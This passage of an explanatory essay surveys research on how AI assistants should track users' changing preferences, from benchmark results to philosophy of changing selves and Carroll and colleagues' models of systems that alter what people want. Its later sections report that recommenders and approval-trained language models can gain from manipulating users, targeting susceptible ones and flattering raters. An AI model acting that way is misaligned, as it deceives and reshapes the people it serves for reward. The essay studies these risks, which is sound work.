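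The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly. To see whether models were relying on old preferences, Li and colleagues looked at the wrong answers. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25 per cent of them would match the outdated preference. The actual share averaged 29.2 per cent and was above 25 per cent for every model. Every model also did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average.

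The result is consistent across models but depends on which model wrote the questions. On questions written by OpenAI's o3, 38.2 per cent of errors fell on the outdated preference. On those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which together make up 77 per cent of the total, the figures were 25.7 and 24.6 per cent, almost exactly what evenly spread errors would give. Most of the excess therefore comes from o3's questions. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences is steadier but small, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three writers. The 25 models averaged only 27.9 per cent correct on preferences that had never changed, so most of their errors were not caused by preference change.

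### What happens when the user states the change

A smaller test with two newer models gives clearer evidence. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues kept only the relevant conversations, then added one sentence in which the user says what she now prefers.

| What the model sees | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
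| Relevant conversations, with the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Cutting the history to a median of about 5,300 tokens did not help, so length was not the main obstacle. Stating the change added 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked about as well, which suggests the models were not just matching words. GPT-6 Astra gained most on the 109 questions where the event was the only evidence of the change, rising from 20.2 to 46.8 per cent.

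Even when the user states the change, GPT-6 Astra gets about half the questions wrong. Some of the replies may be hard to tell apart. When the two models read the replies one at a time and named the preference each expressed, they gave the intended answer about 82 per cent of the time.

People can usually infer the new preference. Three annotators saw the old preference and what the user said about the event, and a majority picked the intended new preference on 87 per cent of 60 questions. They had an easier task than the models, because Li and colleagues showed them which preference and event to consider.

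But an event that suggests a new preference does not guarantee one. Someone who becomes a chief executive may still enjoy long philosophical discussions. In HorizonBench, a language model wrote the event to explain the change in preference, so the link between the two is probably stronger than in real life. An unsure assistant could ask the user, as PAHF does, but a multiple-choice test does not allow that.

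### Why retrieval did not help

Many assistants handle long histories by searching them for passages related to the current request. Li and colleagues tested four ways of picking ten turns from the history: a keyword search, two searches by similarity of meaning, and taking the latest ten. All four lowered accuracy on changed preferences for all five models. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1 per cent to between 40.3 and 42.8 per cent.

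A search for passages about how Chen likes to be comforted will not find a conversation about a fire. The keyword search found the conversation containing the life event for 18.5 per cent of questions, slightly less often than picking turns at random (22.1 per cent). It also retrieved only ten of 4,300 turns, so a search that retrieved more might miss less.

Taking notes did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to read the relevant conversations, write down any preference that had changed and why, and then answer from their notes. The models scored 21.5 and 42.0 per cent, respectively, worse than when they answered directly from the conversations. If a model fails to infer the change while reading, its notes will contain the old preference without the evidence against it.

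Later conversations expressed the new preference more often than the old one in about two thirds of the histories. A program that could recognise every such remark and simply counted them would often have picked the right preference. On the histories by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3, however, the 25 models were less accurate when the new preference was the more frequent one.

### Other tests of changing preferences

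Several other benchmarks from 2026 cover related problems. Li and colleagues describe STALE, which tests whether a model notices that a later remark has invalidated an earlier fact, and Memora, which penalises a model for relying on obsolete memories. Unlike both, HorizonBench offers the old preference as one of the answers.

In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) test longer series of changes, in which a preference may shift several times. They criticise memories that keep only the latest state. If Maya gives up climbing because of an injury, an assistant that overwrites its note will have no record of her old preference when she recovers. Their memory system logs each change with the old note, the new note, the reason and the evidence. It improved results by an average of only 1.5 per cent across tests of changing software, computer tasks and preferences.

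In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) deal with change within a single conversation. They trained separate tutoring styles, one for explaining and one for asking questions, and a small program that chooses between them after each student reply. A language model played the students, so these changes were also simulated.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to real drift. It starts from more than a million records of what people liked, shared or scrolled past on social media, covering 200 users for 30 days. Nobody scripted the preference shifts in these records. But to protect privacy, the source dataset draws each synthetic user's history from a pool of about ten people with similar interests. If such a user watches film clips for two weeks and climbing videos for the next two, one person's taste may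 have changed, or the records may come from two different people.

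## Can choices show whether a change is learning, a new taste or noise?

A system can follow a shift in someone's choices without knowing what caused it. Suppose Maya spends five free evenings at the cinema and the next five at the climbing wall. She may have been indifferent all along and picked at random, her taste may have changed at the midpoint, or she may have discovered then that she would always have enjoyed climbing. In the last two cases, we assume that she picks what she currently thinks is best on nine evenings in ten.

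| Explanation | Probability of these ten choices |
|---|---|
| Noise (constant indifference) | 0.5<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.001 |
| Taste change at the midpoint | 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35 |
| Taste discovery at the midpoint | 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35 |

The choices are strong evidence against noise, and no other constant taste fits them better than indifference. The comparison slightly favors a switch, because we placed it at the midpoint after seeing the choices. If the assistant had allowed in advance for a switch after any of the first nine evenings, in either direction, the average probability of the choices would be 0.024, still 25 times their probability under noise.

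But Maya's choices can't show whether her taste changed or she discovered an old one, because both explanations predict those choices equally well. If the assistant considered discovery twice as likely as change before seeing her choices, it should still do so afterwards, and observing another hundred evenings at the wall wouldn't alter that. Stigler and Becker's account, in which her taste is fixed and her skill grows, fits the choices equally well.

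Whether Maya had misjudged climbing or her taste changed hardly matters for tomorrow's booking, since she will probably want to climb either way. It matters more when the assistant interprets her other choices. If she had misjudged climbing all along, she may also be misjudging pottery, which she has never tried and always refuses. If her taste changed, the assistant has less reason to doubt those refusals.

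### Preferences and beliefs can trade places

Economists have long known that a change in beliefs can look like a change in preferences. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers another player part of a sum of money. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

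Manski considers proposers with two possible aims and three possible beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept. With $100 to divide, they would make these offers:

| Believed chance of acceptance | Wants the most for herself | Cares equally about both players |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0 to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $50 | $50 | $50 |
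| Rises from 0 to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers offer $50, and two of those four are selfish. An observer who sees only the offer cannot tell a fair proposer from a selfish one who fears rejection. Similarly, Maya may avoid the wall because she dislikes climbing or because she wrongly expects to dislike it.

She could also learn about the world rather than herself, for example that the last bus from the wall runs later than she thought. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* points out that the assistive bandit leaves out this kind of learning, because its learner is uncertain only about rewards.

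### An impossibility result

Manski's proposers choose well given their beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption too. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The paper also assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

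Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. If Maya climbs whenever she can, all of these descriptions fit:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Climbing is worth more than the cinema | Picks the best option |
| Climbing is worth less than the cinema | Picks the worst option |
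| Everything is worth 0 | Climbs, whatever the rewards are |
| Whatever Maya does is worth 1, anything else 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward |

An assistant that cannot choose between these descriptions may serve Maya very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a machine does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function. If each activity could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Maya, the wrong one could leave her 2 worse off in an evening than the right one. The assistant could limit her average loss to 1 by tossing a coin, and no other strategy guarantees less.

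This is a worse problem than the degeneracy Ng and Russell described. An observer can largely overcome that degeneracy by watching an expert in enough different environments. But the planner in the table's second row picks the worst option in every environment, so more environments would not rule it out.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the descriptions in the table's bottom two rows. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward function and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Any such program contains enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The descriptions in the bottom two rows add only a few lines to that minimum, so they are among the simplest available. For example, a program describing a Maya who loves climbing and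 seeks it out needs only two signs flipped to describe one who hates climbing and still seeks it out.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right description takes a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as flipping a sign take little code. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable" here. They also conjecture that the true description of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify human biases in great detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But their conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the true description were the simplest, its opposite would be about as simple.

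The same ambiguity affects manipulation. Suppose a program shows someone manipulative adverts and she then buys the products. The adverts may have given her a new taste, which she now acts on sensibly, or they may have left her taste unchanged but stopped her from acting on it. Her purchases fit both explanations equally well.

### What modest assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. If we assume that Maya usually chooses what she expects to enjoy, we can rule out that she seeks misery or ignores her own likings. If we also assume that she sometimes makes mistakes, we can rule out that everything she does is exactly what she wanted.

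*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds particular mistakes into the model. Its program infers preferences together with false beliefs and a tendency to give in to immediate temptation. People who were shown the same choices also explained them by such systematic mistakes. A less restrictive approach is to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) starts by assuming that people are roughly rational, then lets the program adjust its planner to fit what they do.

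The assumptions will never be exactly right, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. It also gives conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. In its experiments, better models of people consistently gave better estimates of their rewards, which suggests that the worst case is uncommon.

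None of this distinguishes a change in Maya's taste from a discovery, because in both cases she sensibly chooses what she currently expects to enjoy. To tell them apart, the assistant needs to know something about how she reached her choice. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. If she wants his money and judges by her cards, she calls because she expects to win. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win and judges by his confidence, she also calls, because she expects to lose. An observer might be able to tell which she wants by reading the procedure in her head, or by seeing what she does when she already knows Bob's hand.

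In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong proposed looking for preferences in people's internal models, meaning what they picture when they think an outcome would be good or embarrassing. That seems the right place to look, but for now an assistant can learn about those models mainly by asking people.

### Telling a learner from someone whose taste moves

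Choices can do more if the observer sees many people over time. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, and Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, compare people who are learning about a fixed taste with people whose tastes evolve. In a single period, the two kinds of people can make exactly the same choices. Over several periods, a learner has to satisfy an extra condition. If *v* is her true taste, her estimate of it at time *t* is

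$$v_t = E[\,v \mid \text{what she knows at time } t\,]$$

So her best forecast of tomorrow's estimate is today's. If she expected to rate climbing higher tomorrow, she would already rate it higher now.

Suppose a hundred people value an evening at the cinema at 3. Each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that climbing is worth 8 to them and a 70 per cent chance that it is worth −2, so they estimate its value at 1 and choose the cinema. If their beliefs are accurate and they then find out what climbing is worth to them, about 30 will switch. Learning could not explain all hundred switching, because their average estimate would have risen from 1 to above 3. A few months of practice could explain it if the practice gave everyone a taste for climbing.

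Frick and colleagues use a weaker version of this condition, which they call consumption inertia. At least some of the people who chose the cinema when climbing was also available must choose it again when they next face just those two options. They prove that when today's choice does not affect tomorrow's options, this is the only condition that distinguishes learning from other evolving tastes in their model.

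Choices made in advance provide another test of whether a change is learning or a new taste. Someone who is only learning what she likes, and who prefers the cinema for tonight, should also prefer it for an evening six months from now, because her present estimate is her best guess for both. Someone who knows that practice is changing her taste might book the cinema for tonight and the climbing wall for the later date.

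Both tests assume that people forecast their own tastes without bias, and there is good evidence that they don't. If Maya has projection bias, she will book the cinema for the autumn even though her taste is about to change, so she will look like a learner. Conversely, if nearly all beginners underrate climbing, nearly all of them could switch to it simply because they learn how good it is. The tests also need choice frequencies from many similar people, but the assistant observes only Maya.

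### Unstable answers about kidneys

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for these kinds of change in real people. Their participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

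Each session had 60 comparisons. Six cases came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time so that people would not recognise them. Response instability is how often someone gave an answer other than their most common one to a repeated case. It averaged between 6 and 20 per cent, depending on the case, and was higher when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced.

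Keswani and colleagues argue that this inconsistency is more than random noise, because people were less consistent on cases they found difficult, when they weighed more features and when they took longer to decide. But the link with difficulty doesn't show this, because the Boltzmann model also predicts more inconsistency when two options are close in value, even if the person's preferences never change. For example, someone with fixed priorities could still choose against her preferred patient about 10 per cent of the time.

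They also measured model instability. For each participant, they fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers, then checked how often the models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, after allowing for chance. Some disagreement is inevitable when a model estimates eight weights from 60 answers. But agreement also fell as the time between sessions grew, with a weak correlation of −0.12, and estimation error alone would not cause that.

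By splitting participants at the median of each measure, they formed four groups:

| Answers to repeated cases | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They did the same, but started with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little changed, and they kept using many features |
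| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The weights they gave to features shifted a great deal |

The differences between the groups suggest that people change their answers for more than one reason, but each pattern has several possible causes. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired or may have worked out what they thought. The large shifts in the last group could be genuine reconsideration or careless answering. Those participants decided faster than the ones who were unstable only in their answers, which fits careless answering. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even repeated choices don't show why people changed, and that this seems to be a fundamental limit of learning from choices.

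The instability made people harder to predict. Error rates for participants who were unstable on both measures were higher than for those who were stable on both, by 16 percentage points with a separate neural network for each person and by 5 points with a single language model trained on everyone's answers. Much of that gap would appear even if nobody's priorities had changed, because no model can predict random answers. Errors on later answers are better evidence of change, since pure noise would have kept the error rate level over time. In three of four tests on the least stable group, a model trained on one session made more mistakes the further ahead it had to predict.

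The study covers a short time, with sessions about 45 hours apart on average. Those who completed all five took a little over eight days, and at most about two weeks. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients. The study is good evidence that people's answers vary from one day to the next, but it did not follow anyone through a life-changing experience, so it can't show how far someone's priorities move after she has a child or gives a kidney to her brother.

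### Evidence beyond choices

The assistant could look for several other kinds of evidence about Maya's switch to climbing. We would expect them to come out roughly as follows:

| Evidence | Taste discovery | Taste change |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings of any climbing before the switch | Already good | Poor |
| What she now thinks of her earlier choices | She was wrong about climbing | She was right at the time |
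| Her stated reason | Something she found out | Something she now cares about |
| Time taken to choose | Long at first, then short | Short before and after, longer in between |

The ratings would be the most useful. Suppose that if Maya's switch was a discovery, she would have enjoyed 70 per cent of climbing evenings from the start, and that if her taste changed, she would have enjoyed only 20 per cent before the switch. If she had tried climbing five times in the spring and enjoyed it once, that record would be about 14 times as probable under a taste change as under a discovery. Ratings from after the switch don't help, because she enjoys climbing by then on either explanation. An assistant that arranges an early trial and asks how it went therefore collects evidence it cannot get later.

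But repeated trials may also create the taste they are meant to measure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which surveys research on why preferences change, reports that choosing something can change how much people like it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Discovery and taste change are therefore probably hardest to tell apart when an activity is new to someone.

Her judgement of her earlier choices is easier to get, but memory distorts it. The students in the study by Molouki and colleagues remembered less change than had taken place, so even if Maya's taste did change, she might insist that she would always have loved climbing. It would be better to ask her in the spring how likely she is to enjoy it and record her answer. Manski recommends collecting beliefs as probabilities like this. If she had said "about 50 per cent" without ever having climbed, a discovery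 would be a natural explanation, whereas "5 per cent" after a dozen sessions would make a taste change more likely.

People's stated reasons deserve some weight but can be inaccurate. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. Those whose answers were most stable gave the least accurate reports, apparently because they relied on few features but reported relying on more. The difference between groups was only just statistically significant.

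Response times show how strongly someone prefers what she picks. Suppose Maya values climbing over the cinema by 1 on six evenings in ten, and the cinema over climbing by 5 on the other four. She picks climbing 60 per cent of the time, although the cinema is worth 1.4 more to her on average. If she hesitates before choosing climbing but picks the cinema at once, her response times show that average preference, which the percentages don't. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that when response times meet a simple condition, an observer can infer which option someone prefers without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar result for language models that adapt to a new person from a few examples. Choices alone are not always enough for these models to adapt, but choices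 with response times are, if people decide in the way the paper's model assumes.

Response times are harder to use to explain a change. In the spring, Maya might have turned down climbing instantly because she was mistakenly sure she would hate it. *ResponseRank* (2025) also cautions that the link between speed and strength of preference is complicated. On a phone, a slow answer may only mean she was reading a message.

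Knowing about a life event helps mainly to distinguish a real change from noise. If the assistant had known in advance that Maya's closest friend would take up climbing at the midpoint, it would have had reason to expect a switch to climbing then. Her ten choices would be about 14 times stronger evidence against noise than if the switch could have come at any time and in either direction. But the friend may have told Maya what climbing is like, given her a taste for it over several weeks, or been good company at the wall, so the assistant would still have to ask her whether she would go alone.

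## Which preferences should a system serve when earlier and later ones disagree?

Suppose Maya tells the assistant that she would climb alone, and that the wall bored her until she had practised for months, so her taste has changed. The assistant can use her current taste to book tomorrow evening, but it also has to plan the coming year, and that plan will affect what she likes by the end of it. The plan may suit her present tastes but not her later ones, or the reverse, so someone has to decide which should count.

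### What a person owes to earlier selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered someone who had always wanted to be a poet and then changed his mind. It seems odd for him to write poems now just because he once wanted to. Some philosophers, including Richard Brandt, have argued that past desires are irrelevant to a present choice.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, disagrees. He argues that someone who has justly benefited from an earlier self's sacrifices owes that self's preferences some weight. His example is Blandine, who for years wanted above all to play music in a band. She saw less of her school friends so that she could practise, and she studied hard so that she could support herself. Then she lost interest in music and took up particle physics, and two weeks later a university offered her a place, which she owes to the work she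 did for the sake of music. Pettigrew compares her to a woman who has benefited from her grandmother's sacrifices and gives some weight to what her grandmother cared about. By this argument, the former poet may owe his younger self something if he still benefits from what that self gave up. Maya seems to owe nothing to the film-lover she was in spring, because that earlier self made no sacrifices for her.

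More generally, Pettigrew thinks of a person as something like a company whose members are selves with different values. The value of an option *a* is a weighted average of how much each self values it:

$$U(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(a)$$

The weights α add up to 1. Only the values need averaging. For probabilities, the person can use her current beliefs, which should already take account of her earlier ones.

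The rule values each option by the preferences of the selves a person would have if she chose it. If the child-free woman from earlier stays as she is, her present and later selves both value that at 8. If she has a child, her present self values that at 3 and her later self at 9, so with equal weights it is worth 6. Under this rule, she should stay child-free unless her present self gets less than a sixth of the weight. The calculation assumes that these numbers are on one scale, which is disputed.

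The main objection to the proposal is that rationality does not fix the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates this with Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension payments to charity. He wants to do so now, but after he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit, and that people can reasonably give more weight to selves who resemble their present one. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits, although it seems reasonable for her to give more weight to her later, morally better values. Pettigrew's theory allows either choice, so it offers Fernanda little guidance. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could do much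 better.

If an assistant averages the preferences of Maya's earlier and later selves, its designer chooses the weights for her, whereas Fernanda can at least choose her own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that dividing a person into time-slices ignores the practical unity that makes her one person.

### A model in which the machine can change the person

Carroll and colleagues study the case in which a machine makes the decisions. Their model, the Dynamic Reward MDP, extends the Markov decision process by adding the person's cognitive state, θ. This covers anything about her that affects how she judges what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the transition rule gives the next situation and the next cognitive state together:

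$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. Sometimes one policy is best by every standard she could come to have. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which standard applies, even if the state includes her tastes.

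Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. A system can show him one, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original views. He values the two actions as follows:

| | Bob's original view | Bob's view as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Show him a conspiracy theory | −100 | 100 |
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises reward as Bob feels it at each moment. The first conspiracy theory gives a reward of −100, because the original Bob judges it, and each later one gives +100, because Bob is by then a believer. The total is 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, and 100 over three steps, compared with 30. So a system that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects beforehand.

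Even if we give the original Bob's dislike more weight by setting it at −1,000, the system still converts him once it plans 13 steps ahead. We could make the penalty grow with the length of the plan, but then the believer could raise his numbers too, and Carroll and colleagues see no natural place for these increases to stop.

They also tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudge now, but once she has energy she will be glad she got it and will want more. Many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would think it should nudge Diana. Since the two problems are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only the rewards and transitions can give both answers.

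### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. They assume the system already knows every reward function the person could have and how each action would change her, so none of the failures below comes from a lack of data.

| Objective | Reason for it | How it fails | What it does to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: judge each moment by her tastes at that moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | The system gains by making her easier to please | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
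| Final reward: judge everything by her tastes at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The system can give her tastes that approve of whatever it did | Converts him, even in one step |
| Initial reward: judge everything by her tastes at the start | If later tastes don't count, there seems to be no reason to change them | It can lock her tastes in, or make her miserable | Leaves him alone, but would keep a believer believing |
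| Natural shifts: judge each moment by the tastes she would have had without the system | She can still grow, and the system's influence does not count | It gives up on helping her tastes improve beyond that, and may still change her | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward: please her at each moment, but never alter how her tastes develop | It forbids influence outright | Often only inaction is left | Leaves him alone |
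| Myopic reward: consider only the next step | The system cannot plan to profit from later tastes | It is less capable, and some influence pays at once | Leaves him alone, but keeps feeding a believer |
| Privileged reward: judge everything by one chosen set of tastes | If one set is correct, the system should use it | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still change her | Depends on which view the designer picks |
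| ParetoUD: do at least as well as inaction by every set of tastes she could have | No possible self is worse off than without the system | Often only inaction qualifies | Leaves him alone |

Several of these resemble what developers already do. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because users click according to their tastes at that moment. Learning a reward function once and training a system on it for long interactions is close to initial reward. People who rate a chatbot's answer after reading it supply something like final reward. Carroll and colleagues present these as rough correspondences, and a chatbot trained only on single answers could also count as myopic.

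### How serving early preferences can lock them in

An assistant that serves only Maya's spring tastes can gain from keeping those tastes from changing, though not from making her easier to please. Suppose that in spring an evening at the cinema was worth 3 to her and an evening at the climbing wall −1. If practice would lead her to choose the wall over the cinema, the assistant counts each evening she does so as a loss of 4. It therefore has a reason to stop her from starting, however much she would come to love climbing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

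They use *Overcooked*, a video game in which players make soup together, to illustrate the problem. One player starts out enjoying only the delivery of finished soups, but doing any task makes him enjoy it more, so if he puts an onion in a pot, he will begin to like that job too. A robot that serves only his original tastes would block his way to the pot, even when the onion would help their score. A robot that serves real-time reward would instead block his way to the plates until he started adding onions, because each soup needs three onions and that job therefore offers him more enjoyment.

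Developers could measure Bob's preferences again every few months, but that may not free him from preferences the system has shaped. If the system has kept showing him conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them at the next measurement.

Serving someone's initial tastes does not guarantee that those tastes will last. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a poet who simply loses interest. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He would never start on his own, but an assistant could motivate him. Living as a poet would then make him hate it. Judged by his initial ambition, the best plan is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would value each step of his new life at −10.

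Lock-in can also be gradual. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person's values and her assistant's estimate of them. At each step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values, and the assistant's influence pulls her values a fraction α of the way back towards the estimate. She also learns from her surroundings which values suit those surroundings.

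If those surroundings change at a steady pace, and we ignore chance and the influence of other people, their equations imply that she lags behind the values that would suit her by 1 + α/λ times as much as she would without the assistant. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, she is three times as far behind. If the assistant updates its picture faster, with λ = 0.5, that falls to 1.4 times. Tomašev and colleagues also favour assistants that adapt. But they chose the strength of the influence themselves, so the model shows how lock-in could happen, not how strong it is among real users.

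### When every possible self has a veto

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters UD stand for "unambiguously desirable", which means that a policy π does at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The system must choose a passing policy that cannot be improved according to one reward function without becoming worse according to another. For Bob, only inaction passes, because by his original preferences, showing him even one theory is worse than leaving him alone, whatever he thinks of it afterwards.

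How much the rule permits depends on what counts as inaction. Suppose Maya values an evening at the cinema at 3 both before and after she learns to climb, and values an evening at the climbing wall at −1 before and 5 after. If she would stay home every evening without the assistant, at a value of 0, the assistant may schedule climbing for up to three quarters of her evenings and the cinema for the rest. At that limit, her earlier self gets an average of exactly 0 and her later self gets 4.5. The rule also permits any smaller share of climbing, including none, and does not rank these options. But if Maya would go to the cinema every evening without the assistant, even one evening at the wall makes her earlier self worse off, so the rule forbids it.

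The rule also gives a veto to selves that only manipulation could produce. If the assistant could turn Maya into someone who hated leaving the house, that possible Maya would object to both films and climbing, even though nobody intends to create her. A designer could exclude such selves, but would first have to decide which changes are illegitimate, and ParetoUD was supposed to avoid that decision. *Constructive Alignment* (Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran) concludes that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real settings. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

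### A system that makes its own evidence

An assistant that supplies Maya's experiences also affects the choices and ratings it later learns from. Suppose she values the cinema at 3 and climbing at 2.9, and each evening spent on an activity raises its value to her by 0.05. If the assistant books 40 films, the cinema rises to 5 and climbing stays at 2.9. If it books 40 evenings of climbing instead, climbing rises to 4.9 and the cinema stays at 3. In both cases she honestly rates the booked activity higher at the end, so her ratings support whichever choice the assistant made.

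More data of this kind would not reveal the problem, since the ratings are accurate. The assistant could book some of each activity, as a helper does for someone still learning her own tastes, but those evenings would also change Maya's tastes. To measure its own effect, the assistant would need evidence of how her tastes would have developed under different bookings, perhaps from people like her who had other assistants or none.

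Kanwal and Tran model what a system does separately from how it presents options or asks for opinions, because both can change what people want. If the assistant always lists the cinema first, the designer who chose that order has influenced Maya, even though no algorithm learned to influence her.

### Planning further ahead

Whether a system gains by changing someone's preferences can depend on how far ahead it plans. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about simple cases in which a person has one of two reward functions, the system can move her from the old one to the new one but not back, and nothing happens by chance. They compare the best average reward per step that the system could achieve without changing her, judged by her old tastes, with the average it could achieve after changing her, judged by her new ones. If the second average is higher by some fixed margin, a system that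 maximises real-time reward will always change her, provided it plans far enough ahead.

This happens because the change causes a limited loss, while the gain recurs at every step. Suppose it takes 30 evenings to give Maya the taste for shopping channels described earlier, which raises their value to her from 0 to 6, while a film stays at 3. She loses 90 in missed films over those 30 evenings, then gains 3 on each later evening. An assistant that plans 50 evenings ahead has no reason to start changing her taste, but one that plans 61 or more ahead does.

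Planning only a short way ahead prevents a system from exerting any influence that takes many steps to carry out or to produce a reward, but it can also leave people worse off. Suppose an honest article is worth 3 to a reader. Clickbait is worth 5, but it disappoints her, so everything she later reads on the site is worth only 1. A system that considers one article at a time picks the clickbait. Over three articles, though, clickbait followed by two others is worth 7 in total, while three honest articles are worth 9. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring planning further ahead.

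A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives more of them time to increase the reward, but it can also reveal harms that a short-sighted system ignores. The system counts these harms only if they lower the reward, and Bob's conversion never does, because he is content as a believer.

### Evidence from simulations and from people

Much of the direct evidence for these incentives comes from simulated users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell trained a program to predict how a recommender would change its users' preferences. In their simulations, recommenders that kept these changes close to shifts the researchers had defined as safe could avoid manipulation and still keep users engaged.

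Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were susceptible to it. Even when only 2 per cent were, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others properly. This is good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation, but weaker evidence of how often it does so with real people, who may be harder to influence or may complain.

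Carroll and colleagues count sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter or agree with users, as a case that has already occurred. If human raters prefer flattering answers, training on their ratings rewards flattery. But a flattering answer can get a good rating without lastingly changing what the rater wants, so sycophancy supports only part of the argument.

We need experiments on people to learn about lasting effects. Tomašev and colleagues cite one in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic facts about the person it was addressing. In a third, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These experiments show that a conversation with a machine can change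 people's minds for some time, but they concern opinions more than tastes, and nobody had trained the systems to make users easier to please.

### Which changes are legitimate?

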